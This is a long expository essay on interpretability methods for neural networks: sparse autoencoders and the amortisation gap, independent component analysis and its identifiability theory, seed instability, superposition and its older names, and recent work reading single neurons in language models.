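Statisticians use the term "amortised inference" for applying one learned formula to every input. The amortisation gap is the amount by which the formula's codes fall short of the best ones. Sparse coding researchers have used amortised inference since at least 2010, when Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun trained networks to predict sparse codes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the gap disappears when the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

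A small example shows why a ReLU encoder may not be expressive enough. Suppose each input contains just one of the three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder has no offsets. To avoid detecting the third atom when only the first or second is present, the encoder must give it a score of zero or less on both of those inputs. But the third atom is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second, so its linear score on an input of (0.6, 0.8) must also be zero or less. The encoder therefore misses the third atom even when nothing else is present, whereas matching pursuit finds it in one step.

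*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. The theorem assumes that there are N possible features, that each input contains at most K of them (K ≥ 2), and that the activations have M dimensions (M < N). It covers cases where a search could recover the features.

The proof starts with N inputs that contain one feature each. The encoder's scores for these inputs, before ReLU, form a table with one row per input. In each row, the feature that is present must get its own coefficient, and every other feature must get zero or less. When two of these inputs are added together, their rows add up too, because the scores are linear. Both features must still get exactly their own coefficients, so neither can have contributed to the other's score. The same holds for every pair, so all the off-diagonal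 entries are zero and the N rows are linearly independent. But the inputs have only M dimensions, so at most M rows can be independent. This is a contradiction, so no such encoder exists.

The theorem rules out an encoder that is right for every possible sparse code, which is more than a useful tool needs. Makhzani and Frey had proved a more hopeful result in 2013. Let μ be the largest overlap between any two atoms, measured by their dot product. If the largest coefficient in the true code is z₁ and the smallest is zₖ, one pass picks out the right atoms whenever

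kμ ≤ zₖ / (2z₁)

With 32 active atoms of equal strength, the guarantee requires μ to be at most 1/64, or about 0.016. Activations in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, have 768 numbers each, and in a dictionary with many more than 768 atoms, some pair must overlap by at least about 0.036. The guarantee therefore does not apply to such a dictionary, although one pass may still work on most inputs.

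O'Neill and colleagues also compared encoders on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. Sparse coding with a search matched the true codes more than 10% better than a sparse autoencoder did. They then trained three encoders on activations from GPT-2 small and had a language model describe the features and use the descriptions to predict where each feature was active. The median score for these predictions was about 0.6 for the standard encoder and 0.83 for one with an extra layer. The third, an iterative search, also scored about 0.6, though O'Neill and colleagues say they had not tuned it well.

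O'Neill and colleagues take this as evidence against Bricken and colleagues' argument for weak encoders. But that argument was also about features the model itself can't use, and a feature can be easy to describe even if the model doesn't use it. O'Neill and colleagues also did not test TopK or JumpReLU.

Later work suggests that a weak encoder does much of its harm during training. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), sparse autoencoders performed much worse than a search, even on artificial data where theory guarantees that the search succeeds. Replacing the encoder with a search while keeping the autoencoder's dictionary did not close the gap, but a dictionary learned by search from the beginning did much better. This fits the earlier finding that correcting coefficients after training recovers only part of the loss.

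Tang, Saini and Yao (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly attribute dead atoms to training, which can settle on a poor dictionary that no small adjustment improves. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that hard selection rules make dead atoms more common, much as Makhzani and Frey observed with small k.

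Searching is still slow. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained encoders with a version of matching pursuit that recalculates all the coefficients. For one compact type of dictionary, the two methods picked about 82% of the same atoms, and recalculating the coefficients improved accuracy a little but made encoding 2.6 times slower. With an ordinary dictionary, the full search was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

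Each encoder also carries an assumption about how features occur:

| Encoder | When it uses an atom | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | The score is positive after the offset | Smaller coefficients are better, even at equal sparsity |
| TopK | The score is among the k largest | Every input contains the same number of features |
| Gated and JumpReLU | The score passes a threshold learned for that atom | One cut-off per feature works for all inputs |
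| Matching pursuit | The atom best matches what is still unexplained | Features add up in stages, each at right angles to what came before |

Gao and colleagues themselves think a fixed k is probably not ideal, since some words plausibly need more features than others.

### Which lessons came late

When researchers took up an older encoder, they generally credited it. Gao and colleagues name the k-sparse autoencoder in their abstract, and the work on matching pursuit cites the 1993 paper. Both are cases of repurposing, whereas the best candidate for rediscovery is the separation of selection from magnitude. Rajamanoharan and colleagues present it as their key insight in April 2024 and cite Konda and colleagues only in July, for the threshold function. That order suggests, but doesn't prove, that they found the older paper in between.

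Safety researchers were slow to apply the lesson about shrinkage, even though it had not been forgotten. Robert Tibshirani had described the effect in 1996, in a well-known paper on the same penalty. Bricken and colleagues still used the penalty in October 2023, and the alternatives arrived between April and July 2024, after Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey had drawn attention to the problem in sparse autoencoders. The history of dead atoms is similar, except that safety researchers mostly devised their own remedies. Gao and colleagues tested such remedies but did not include Makhzani and Frey's method of gradually lowering k, so it is unclear whether the older fix would have been enough.

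TopK needs little more computing power than a standard autoencoder, so computing power does not explain the delay. Someone who knew the 2013 paper could have tried its method on language models in 2023, and might have saved the field about eight months of work with a worse encoder. But that paper reported error rates on images of digits and toys, using dictionaries of at most a few thousand atoms, and gave no particular reason to expect better features from a language model. A dictionary of 16 million atoms also required custom code and new remedies for dead atoms.

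## Independent component analysis

Dictionary learning looks for a set of directions from which each data point can be rebuilt using only a few. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the distribution of the data is as far from a bell curve as possible. It is older than most of the encoders above and takes much less compute. Interpretability researchers tried it as a baseline in 2023, and a paper from June 2026 argues that they underestimated it. There is an unusually clear theory of when ICA must find the true components, a question that matters just as much for sparse autoencoders.

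### Unmixing two voices

Suppose two people talk at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a sum of both voices, with the nearer one louder. ICA can recover the voices from the recordings alone if they are independent, meaning that the state of one voice gives no clue about the other. Call the voices s₁ and s₂, and let the recordings be

x₁ = 2s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ + 2s₂

To keep the arithmetic simple, let each voice be silent (zero) 80% of the time and otherwise either √5 or −√5, equally often. Each voice then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

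ICA begins by centring the data, which means subtracting each recording's average (here already zero). Next comes whitening, which produces new coordinates that are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. The two recordings are correlated because both contain both voices, but their sum and difference are not. Dividing the sum and the difference by their standard deviations gives

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√18 = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

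z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Principal component analysis stops here. Its components are the sum and the difference, and each still contains equal parts of both voices.

ICA must still find the right rotation. Every rotation of z₁ and z₂ leaves them uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, so correlations can't show which rotation is right. ICA instead uses the shape of the distribution. A sum of independent quantities usually looks more like a bell curve than the quantities themselves do, so the directions along which the data looks least like a bell curve should correspond to the separate voices.

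One measure of this is excess kurtosis. For a coordinate with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, it is the average fourth power minus 3. A bell curve scores 0, and data with rare large values score above 0. Each voice here scores 0.2 × 25 − 3 = 2. A mixture at angle θ scores

kurtosis(s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ) = 2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ)

This equals 1 at 45 degrees, where whitening left the data, and reaches its maximum of 2 when only one voice remains. The rotation to this maximum gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 = s₁ and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 = s₂. ICA can't recover the order of the voices or their sign. It also can't recover their original volume, since a louder voice and a closer microphone produce the same recording.

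FastICA, which Aapo Hyvärinen published in 1999, is a popular algorithm for finding the rotation. A few extreme values can dominate a fourth power, so FastICA usually replaces it with a gentler function, G(u) = log cosh u. For a direction w of length 1 in the whitened data z, it maximises

J(w) = (E[G(w·z)] − E[G(ν)])²

Here E stands for an average and ν for a variable that follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. In the example, the average of G is about 0.31 for a single voice, 0.35 for an equal mixture and 0.37 for a bell curve, so J is largest for a single voice. The algorithm starts from random perpendicular directions, updates them repeatedly while keeping them perpendicular, and stops when the updates barely change them.

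The method fails if both voices follow a bell curve, also called a Gaussian distribution. The joint density of two independent Gaussian voices is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

The joint density of independent Gaussian voices, centered and scaled to equal variance, depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the voices leaves the distribution unchanged. No amount of data can then distinguish the voices from a rotated mixture of them. In 1994 Pierre Comon proved that independence determines the sources up to order, sign and volume if there are as many recordings as sources, the mixing is linear and reversible, and at most one source is Gaussian.

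Unlike principal component analysis, ICA therefore uses more than variances and correlations. Its directions also do not have to be perpendicular in the original data. In the example they are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the proportions in which each voice reaches the microphones.

The main difference from an overcomplete dictionary is that standard ICA can't return more directions than the data have dimensions. Given two-dimensional data built from the three atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), it would miss at least one. ICA also gives every input a positive or negative score on every component, whereas a sparse code sets most coefficients to zero.

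### From speech to images, brains and words

Several groups developed ICA algorithms in the 1990s. Jean-François Cardoso and Antoine Souloumiac published one for signal processing in 1993. In 1995 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski introduced another, called infomax, and used it to separate mixtures of up to ten speakers. Before these algorithms, statisticians were already searching for non-Gaussian directions with a method called projection pursuit.

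In 1997 Bell and Sejnowski applied ICA to photographs of natural scenes and obtained edge filters, much as Olshausen and Field had with sparse coding. Their paper followed Olshausen and Field's study of overcomplete dictionaries in the same issue of *Vision Research*. Edges in photographs are rare and strong, so searching for sparse codes and searching for non-Gaussian directions can produce similar results.

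Neuroscientists also used ICA on functional MRI data, which track blood flow across the brain, to separate patterns of activity from one another and from effects such as head movement. In 2009 Ingrid Daubechies and colleagues argued that the popular algorithms worked on these data because the components were sparse, not because they were independent. Vince Calhoun and colleagues disputed this in 2013. The argument matters for language models too, because a successful ICA fit doesn't by itself show that the components are independent.

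Timo Honkela and colleagues brought the method to language with WordICA, which applied it to tables of words and their contexts. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) used it on word embeddings of 300 numbers. Many of the resulting axes had an obvious meaning. For example, "ferrari" scored highly on one axis for cars and another for Italian things. On a numerical version of the odd-one-out test, where higher is better, ICA scored 1.57 and principal component analysis scored 1.13.

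Yamagiwa and colleagues then ran ICA separately on embeddings for seven languages. After they matched the axes using translated words, many lined up, including axes for first names, ships and plants. The axes from principal component analysis lined up much less well.

A translation test suggests that the axes they call nearly universal match less closely across languages than the phrase implies. In translation from English into five other languages, ICA found the right word 19% of the time with one set of embeddings and 43% with another. Principal component analysis found it about 1% and 2% of the time, and a method trained directly on translation pairs found it 85% and 79% of the time.

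### The 2023 baseline

Four months later, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared sparse autoencoders with ICA and other methods. Because ICA converged slowly, the researchers ran it on about 4 million residual stream activations, while the autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million. According to *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026), the comparison used a standard FastICA program that ran on a CPU and had not been adapted to language models.

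Cunningham and colleagues found that the autoencoder's features were much easier to interpret in the early layers of the small model they studied. By layer 4, ICA scored about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder improved little on any of the alternatives, of which ICA was the best. They explained ICA's performance by arguing that when many features overlap, their combined interference should look roughly like a bell curve, so a genuine feature should stand out by its rare large values. They also found a weak correlation between kurtosis and interpretability, which fits this explanation.

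ICA was thus a weak baseline mainly in the early layers, and it was fitted on less data than the sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues understood ICA and chose it deliberately, but they cited no earlier work on it, including the studies that applied it to words. Readers had little reason to suspect that a better implementation might change the result.

### ICA Lens

Liu and Han returned to ICA because of the cost of sparse autoencoders. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of them, required 4 to 16 billion tokens of training data per autoencoder and more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million activations per layer, using a version of FastICA for graphics processors. They made three changes to the procedure:

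1. They scaled every activation to the same length before centring, because a few very long vectors made the algorithm unstable.
2. FastICA normally rejects a fit until every component has stopped moving. If this strict rule failed, they accepted a fit in which about 95% of the components had settled, and marked the rest as unstable.
3. If a layer failed both rules, they halved the number of components and tried again, down to a minimum of 16.

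The first two changes had the following effect on the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small:

| Activations | Layers accepted under the strict rule | Layers accepted with the 95% rule as a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 6 |
| Scaled to equal length | 8 | 10 |

The total number of iterations fell from 3,492 to 2,741. Liu and Han call the rise from 2 layers to 10 a 400% increase, but two of the eight extra layers come from relaxing the standard. Convergence also does not guarantee a good fit, since nine layers passed the strict rule with only 1,000 activations, barely more than the 768 dimensions.

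The inputs that activate the components provide better evidence. Liu and Han hand-labelled 50 randomly chosen components from each of three models and were highly confident of 127 of the 150 labels. For each of those 127 components, a second expert wrote sentences that should or should not activate it, and judged 121 of the labels supported and six partly supported. One component, labelled "after", scored −22.4 on "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" but only −1.0 with "after" changed to "when". (The sign of a component is arbitrary.) These results show that ICA components are interpretable, but Liu and Han did not audit sparse autoencoder features this way, so the results do not show that ICA components are more interpretable than those features.

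Liu and Han compared ICA with sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis using sparse probing, which picks the few features that best separate, for example, world news from other news, and trains a classifier on those features alone. Across eight data sets, ICA was competitive with public sparse autoencoders and consistently better than principal component analysis. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, ICA also beat autoencoders restricted to smaller dictionaries, so having fewer features to choose from doesn't fully explain its success.

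In an intervention test, Liu and Han set the features most associated with a topic to zero and measured the effect on classifiers for that topic and for others. When they zeroed a small or medium number of features, ICA damaged the intended classifier more selectively than the autoencoders did. With larger numbers, the autoencoders did as well as ICA and sometimes better. The project's website, also called *ICA Lens*, explains that removing 500 features takes out a large share of ICA's components, which makes side effects hard to avoid. Liu and Han also warn that the test's results can depend on its settings.

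ICA's most serious weakness is the limit on the number of components, which is 768 for GPT-2 Small and lower in layers where FastICA has trouble. Many ICA components also had no close counterpart among the autoencoder's features. Liu and Han therefore recommend ICA as a quick first look at a model, to help decide where a large dictionary is worth training.

This is repurposing, and most of the new work is engineering. The basic algorithm dates from 1999, and a million activations is less data than Cunningham and colleagues gave it in 2023. Someone could probably have made similar changes in 2023, but the results don't show that the modified algorithm would have replaced sparse autoencoders.

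### When the true components can be found

A problem is identifiable if perfect data would determine the true components, apart from harmless differences such as their order, sign and scale. Linear ICA is identifiable under the conditions of Comon's theorem. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that identifiability is no longer guaranteed if the mixing can be any nonlinear function.

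A simple construction shows why. The first component is the first microphone's recording, unchanged. The second component ranks each of the second microphone's readings, on a scale from 0 to 1, among its readings from all the moments when the first microphone gave the same reading. The ranks are spread evenly whatever the first reading was, so the two components are independent, but the first is still a mixture of both voices. Starting from the other microphone, or from any combination of the two, gives further solutions, so there are infinitely many.

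Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a related result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* ("disentanglement" is another name for much the same goal). We can stretch each of two independent sources until it follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. Rotation doesn't change the Gaussian distribution, so the new pair has exactly the same distribution as the old one, but each member now depends on both original sources. A model built on the new pair can generate the same data, so nobody can tell from the data alone which pair is the true one.

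Locatello and colleagues concluded that the task is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

Both theorems count against the claim that a network trained only on raw data must have recovered the real causes behind the data. They do not show that ICA or sparse autoencoders must fail on a network's activations. The theorems allow any nonlinear mixing, whereas these methods assume that each activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, which rules out most of the alternative solutions.

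Additional information can restore identifiability. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) describe a proof that a network trained to classify objects can recover the underlying variables up to a linear transformation, which would leave only a linear problem to solve. The proof assumes perfect training and as many dimensions as variables. Superposition violates the second assumption, as they point out.

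Comon's guarantee for ICA also fails under superposition. The components may still be useful, but they are not guaranteed to be the model's own features. Sparse coding has separate uniqueness theorems that allow more features than dimensions, but they require the true codes to be sparse enough and the atoms not to overlap too much. Barez and colleagues think strong overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models.

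Even where a unique sparse answer exists, good reconstruction doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found it. Tang and colleagues show that when a dictionary has more atoms than there are true features, an autoencoder can reach zero error in their simplified objective without recovering any of the features. This result shows only that such a failure is possible. A TopK autoencoder they trained on artificial data with 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions recovered 85% of them. Fixing some atoms in advance to known features raised recovery of the remaining features to 88%.

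### Different seeds, different features

A sparse autoencoder starts training with random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seed. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw the same problem in three language models and several types of autoencoder. They conclude that the features an autoencoder learns are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

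The identifiability theorems don't predict this result, because they concern perfect solutions, which training rarely finds. Two runs can produce different answers to a problem with only one correct solution if they get stuck at different wrong ones, or the same answer to a problem with many solutions if the training procedure always favours it. Klindt and colleagues suggest that imperfect encoders and training may explain why the features vary even though sparse codes can be unique in theory.

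Another explanation is closer to the problem of the Gaussian voices. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that unstable features often come from a small group of dimensions that appears in every run but is divided into different features each time, just as two people can agree on where a flat surface lies and still draw different axes on it. Individually, the unstable features had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, which depended mostly on the stable features. The unstable features mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form.

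Disagreement between seeds is therefore a reason to distrust a claim that rests on one rare feature, but not to dismiss the whole dictionary. Nor does agreement prove that a feature is real. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders agreed across seeds more often than TopK ones, but in Tang and colleagues' test, which used different data, the ReLU autoencoder recovered none of the known features.

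Users of ICA had faced the same problem, since FastICA also starts from random directions. In 2004 Johan Himberg, Aapo Hyvärinen and Fabrizio Esposito proposed checking ICA results in brain imaging by running the algorithm many times from different starting points and on resampled data, grouping similar components, and trusting those that recur. Barez and colleagues now say that studies of sparse autoencoders should similarly report how stable the features are across seeds, as well as how accurately they reconstruct the activations.

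## Superposition, its older names, and the return to single neurons

Sparse autoencoders and ICA both look for directions in a network's activations. Researchers turned to directions largely because they had given up on reading neurons one at a time. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Since 2022 the usual explanation has been superposition, in which features outnumber neurons and so have to overlap. Polysemanticity and superposition are both decades-old ideas that have gone by other names. In 2026 several groups went back to single neurons in large language models and found them much easier to read than earlier scores had suggested.

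### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to store three features in two numbers, and each feature is either present (1) or absent (0). A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so the network spaces three directions evenly, 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

It stores a set of features by adding up their directions. To read a feature back, it projects the sum onto that feature's direction and turns a negative result into zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the two steps as

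x = Wf and f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

where f lists the features, the columns of W are the directions, and b is a list of offsets, all zero in this example.

If only the first feature is present, x is (1, 0) and the three projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two are interference, a false signal caused by the overlap between directions. ReLU removes them, so the network recovers all three features correctly. If the first and second features are both present, x is (0.5, 0.87) and the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network recovers the right features but at half their strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the network can't recover anything.

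Sharing therefore reduces error only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, sharing gives an average total squared error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. A network that gave the first two features a dimension each and always read the third as absent would have an average error of p. Sharing cuts the error from 0.1 to 0.0165 when p is 0.1, but raises it from 0.5 to 0.56 when p is 0.5.

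In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the same trade-off in small networks they trained. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network put the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

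Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more directions if the directions need only be nearly perpendicular. One way to make such directions is to flip a coin for each of n entries, writing 1/√n for heads and −1/√n for tails. Two vectors made this way have an overlap larger than ε with probability at most 2exp(−nε²/2). N vectors form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so if N is no more than exp(nε²/4), at least one set of coin flips keeps every pair's overlap to at most ε. For ε = 0.1, this guarantees room for about 268,000 directions in 5,000 dimensions and about 72 billion in 10,000.

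Reading the features back is harder than storing them. If 100 other features are present and each overlaps by 0.1 with the one the network is reading, the interference could reach 10, while the true signal is 1. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the theory, a single linear readout that works for every combination of features needs a width that grows nearly as the square of the number of features present.

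### Distributed codes, compressed sensing and word senses

Psychologists and neuroscientists discussed such codes in the 1980s under the name "distributed representation". Paul Smolensky argued in 1986 that the concepts a network computes with need not correspond to its individual neurons. In 1989 Simon Thorpe compared several ways for neurons to represent coloured shapes. Olah (2023) later used this comparison in *Distributed Representations* to explain superposition.

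With four colours and four shapes, a "local" code uses 16 neurons, one for each combination. A second code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. A dense code needs only four, because four on-off units have 16 possible states. The local code can represent a red circle and a blue square at the same time, but the eight-neuron code can't distinguish that pair from a blue circle and a red square. In the dense code, most neurons have no meaning by themselves.

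Olah argues that "distributed representation" covers two strategies that compete for the same space. The eight-neuron code uses composition, in which separate features combine freely. The dense code uses superposition, which works only if few features combine at once. Olah did not claim the distinction was new and asked readers for references to earlier work that drew it.

Mathematicians studied the recovery problem under the name compressed sensing, a field that grew rapidly in the mid-2000s. Recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter list of weighted sums is normally impossible, because many long lists give the same sums. But it is often possible if most entries in the long list are zero. Engineers use this to shorten MRI scans by taking fewer measurements and then searching for a sparse image that fits them.

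Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied the ideas of sparsity and overlap together to language in 2016, in the first version of their work on ambiguous words. They called these words "polysemous" and described the words' senses as lying in "superposition".

### Was it entanglement under a new name?

In machine learning, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2012 about "entangled" representations, in which a single unit mixes several of the factors that shape the data, such as the lighting in a photograph and the identity of the person in it. Many papers on disentangling these factors followed. In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues described neurons that responded to several unrelated things, and in 2020 they called such neurons "polysemantic" and the suspected cause "superposition." Their best-known example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the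 fronts of cars.

Stephen Casper, a safety researcher, argued in 2023 that this work largely duplicated the literature on entanglement, and that the new terms had cut one group of researchers off from another. The evidence supports his point about vocabulary. "Entanglement" was the more common term in deep learning in 2017 and 2020, and Olah's group mentioned that literature only once in the two papers, without a citation. Earlier researchers would have called a neuron that responds to both cats and cars an entangled unit.

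Casper also points to a method that Anthropic published in 2022, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete so that fewer are active at once. This kind of competition, called lateral inhibition, was an old remedy for entanglement, and the image classifier AlexNet had used a version of it in 2012. Anthropic said little about such precedents in its paper. The method made more neurons interpretable but hurt performance until the team added a normalisation step. They suspected that this step let superposition back in through small activations.

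Superposition differs from the problem that most work on disentanglement addresses. That work almost always assumes fewer underlying factors than the representation has dimensions. If the factors combine linearly, a change of coordinates can give each one its own axis. No change of coordinates can do this for the three features in the plane, which is also why ICA would miss at least one of them. Sparsity makes recovery possible, so the closest ancestors of superposition are compressed sensing and the work on word senses.

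Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that feature superposition "isn't a novel idea" and discuss compressed sensing, disentanglement and distributed codes. They say their new contributions are a direct demonstration that a trained network uses superposition and a theory of when it does. Casper calls their discussion of related work much more thorough than those in the 2017 and 2020 papers. He also thinks Olah's group already knew about entanglement when they wrote those papers, which would mean they renamed a known idea and then made a real addition to it in 2022.

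Polysemanticity is something researchers observe and superposition is one possible cause of it, but people began to treat the new terms as synonyms. Polysemanticity can also arise when random starting weights assign two features to one neuron, even when there are neurons to spare, and training then strengthens this overlap. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because it tracks something the researcher doesn't recognise. For example, a neuron that tracked exponential growth might respond to both compound interest and bacteria, and look like an arbitrary mixture.

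### Why the field left neurons

Researchers studied single neurons in language models before the word "polysemantic" was coined. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found one neuron that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative. Mor Geva and colleagues later examined neurons in a small transformer and found that each responded to an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns. Damai Dai and colleagues located "knowledge neurons" in BERT and adjusted them to change the model's recall of facts.

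Larger surveys were discouraging. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, describes two from 2023. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored neurons in their one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In a project Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. By the most generous measure, only about 1.7% of them were interpretable.

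Many researchers concluded that they had to transform a network's activations before they could interpret them, and sparse autoencoders became the standard way to do so. But both projects had studied small or old models, and automatic explanations were still crude, so the scores could not show how much of the difficulty came from neurons in general rather than from these limitations.

### Circuits of a hundred neurons

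A transformer's neurons sit in blocks called MLPs, usually one per layer. Each block computes its neurons' activations, multiplies them by a matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, noticed that earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the numbers that come out of this multiplication. Each of those numbers is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer, so the comparisons had not tested neurons at all. (The first author is Aryaman Arora, not the Sanjeev Arora who worked on word senses.)

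The researchers, most of them at the nonprofit Transluce, tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for instance, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The test works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to the preference for the right verb, using pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Keep the neurons with the highest estimates and set all the others to their average activations.
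3. Measure how much of the model's preference survives.

The measure in the third step is called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, C is the model with only the chosen neurons working normally, M is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A score of 1 means the chosen neurons account for the whole preference.

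Arora and colleagues found that using the true activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating contributions, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and about 100 were enough to control the behaviour. These circuit sizes count the same neuron at two different words as two. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Neurons are also exact parts of the model, whereas an autoencoder leaves out whatever it fails to reconstruct.

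Even for a task as simple as subject-verb agreement, a small circuit can contain neurons that nobody can explain. In a second task, the model had to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. There the team did find small groups of neurons with clear roles, and changing those groups changed the model's answer.

### Were the first examples misread?

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a broader argument, which he calls a working hypothesis. He helped find the original examples of superposition in InceptionV1 and now thinks they were mistakes. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports his new explanation that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both.

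The 2020 paper also showed a car detector feeding into several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature across those neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

He also retrained the classifier. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in a version with the same size and training data and more modern design choices. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features together, these versions should have had the strangest mixtures, but they didn't.

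This is good evidence that superposition isn't needed to explain the mess in InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent far more than an image classifier does. Cammarata's evidence for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

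Whether a neuron has one job depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, on other voyages and steam engines. He calls this "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots during training as a branch does. One neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and are only a rough guide.

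Gong, Lai and colleagues offer partial support in *Signal in the Noise*. They found that polysemantic structures transfer across models with different designs and training, which would be surprising if each network packed features together arbitrarily. However, they describe the shared associations as not fully intelligible, so a mixture of features can be systematic and still hard to understand.

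Other researchers were less impressed by the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because labeling each neuron falls far short of explaining how millions of them work together. Cammarata agrees that some readers took his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

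### Predicting neurons from descriptions

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word or word piece to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

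Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents investigate neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the neuron was switched off, the model could also simulate its strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo. These tests are much harder than asking whether a description sounds plausible. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

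*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous group, repeated the first test on 23 open models. It counted how many neurons each model had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per word or word piece rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary, single-MLP models. Even with perfect labels, 286,000 neurons would be far too many for a person to read.

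inneratom-ai also found that the original figure left out an expert that is always active. Including it raises the share that Goodfire's procedure keeps from 7.8% to about 18%, although a better ranking of the neurons brings this down to 12%.

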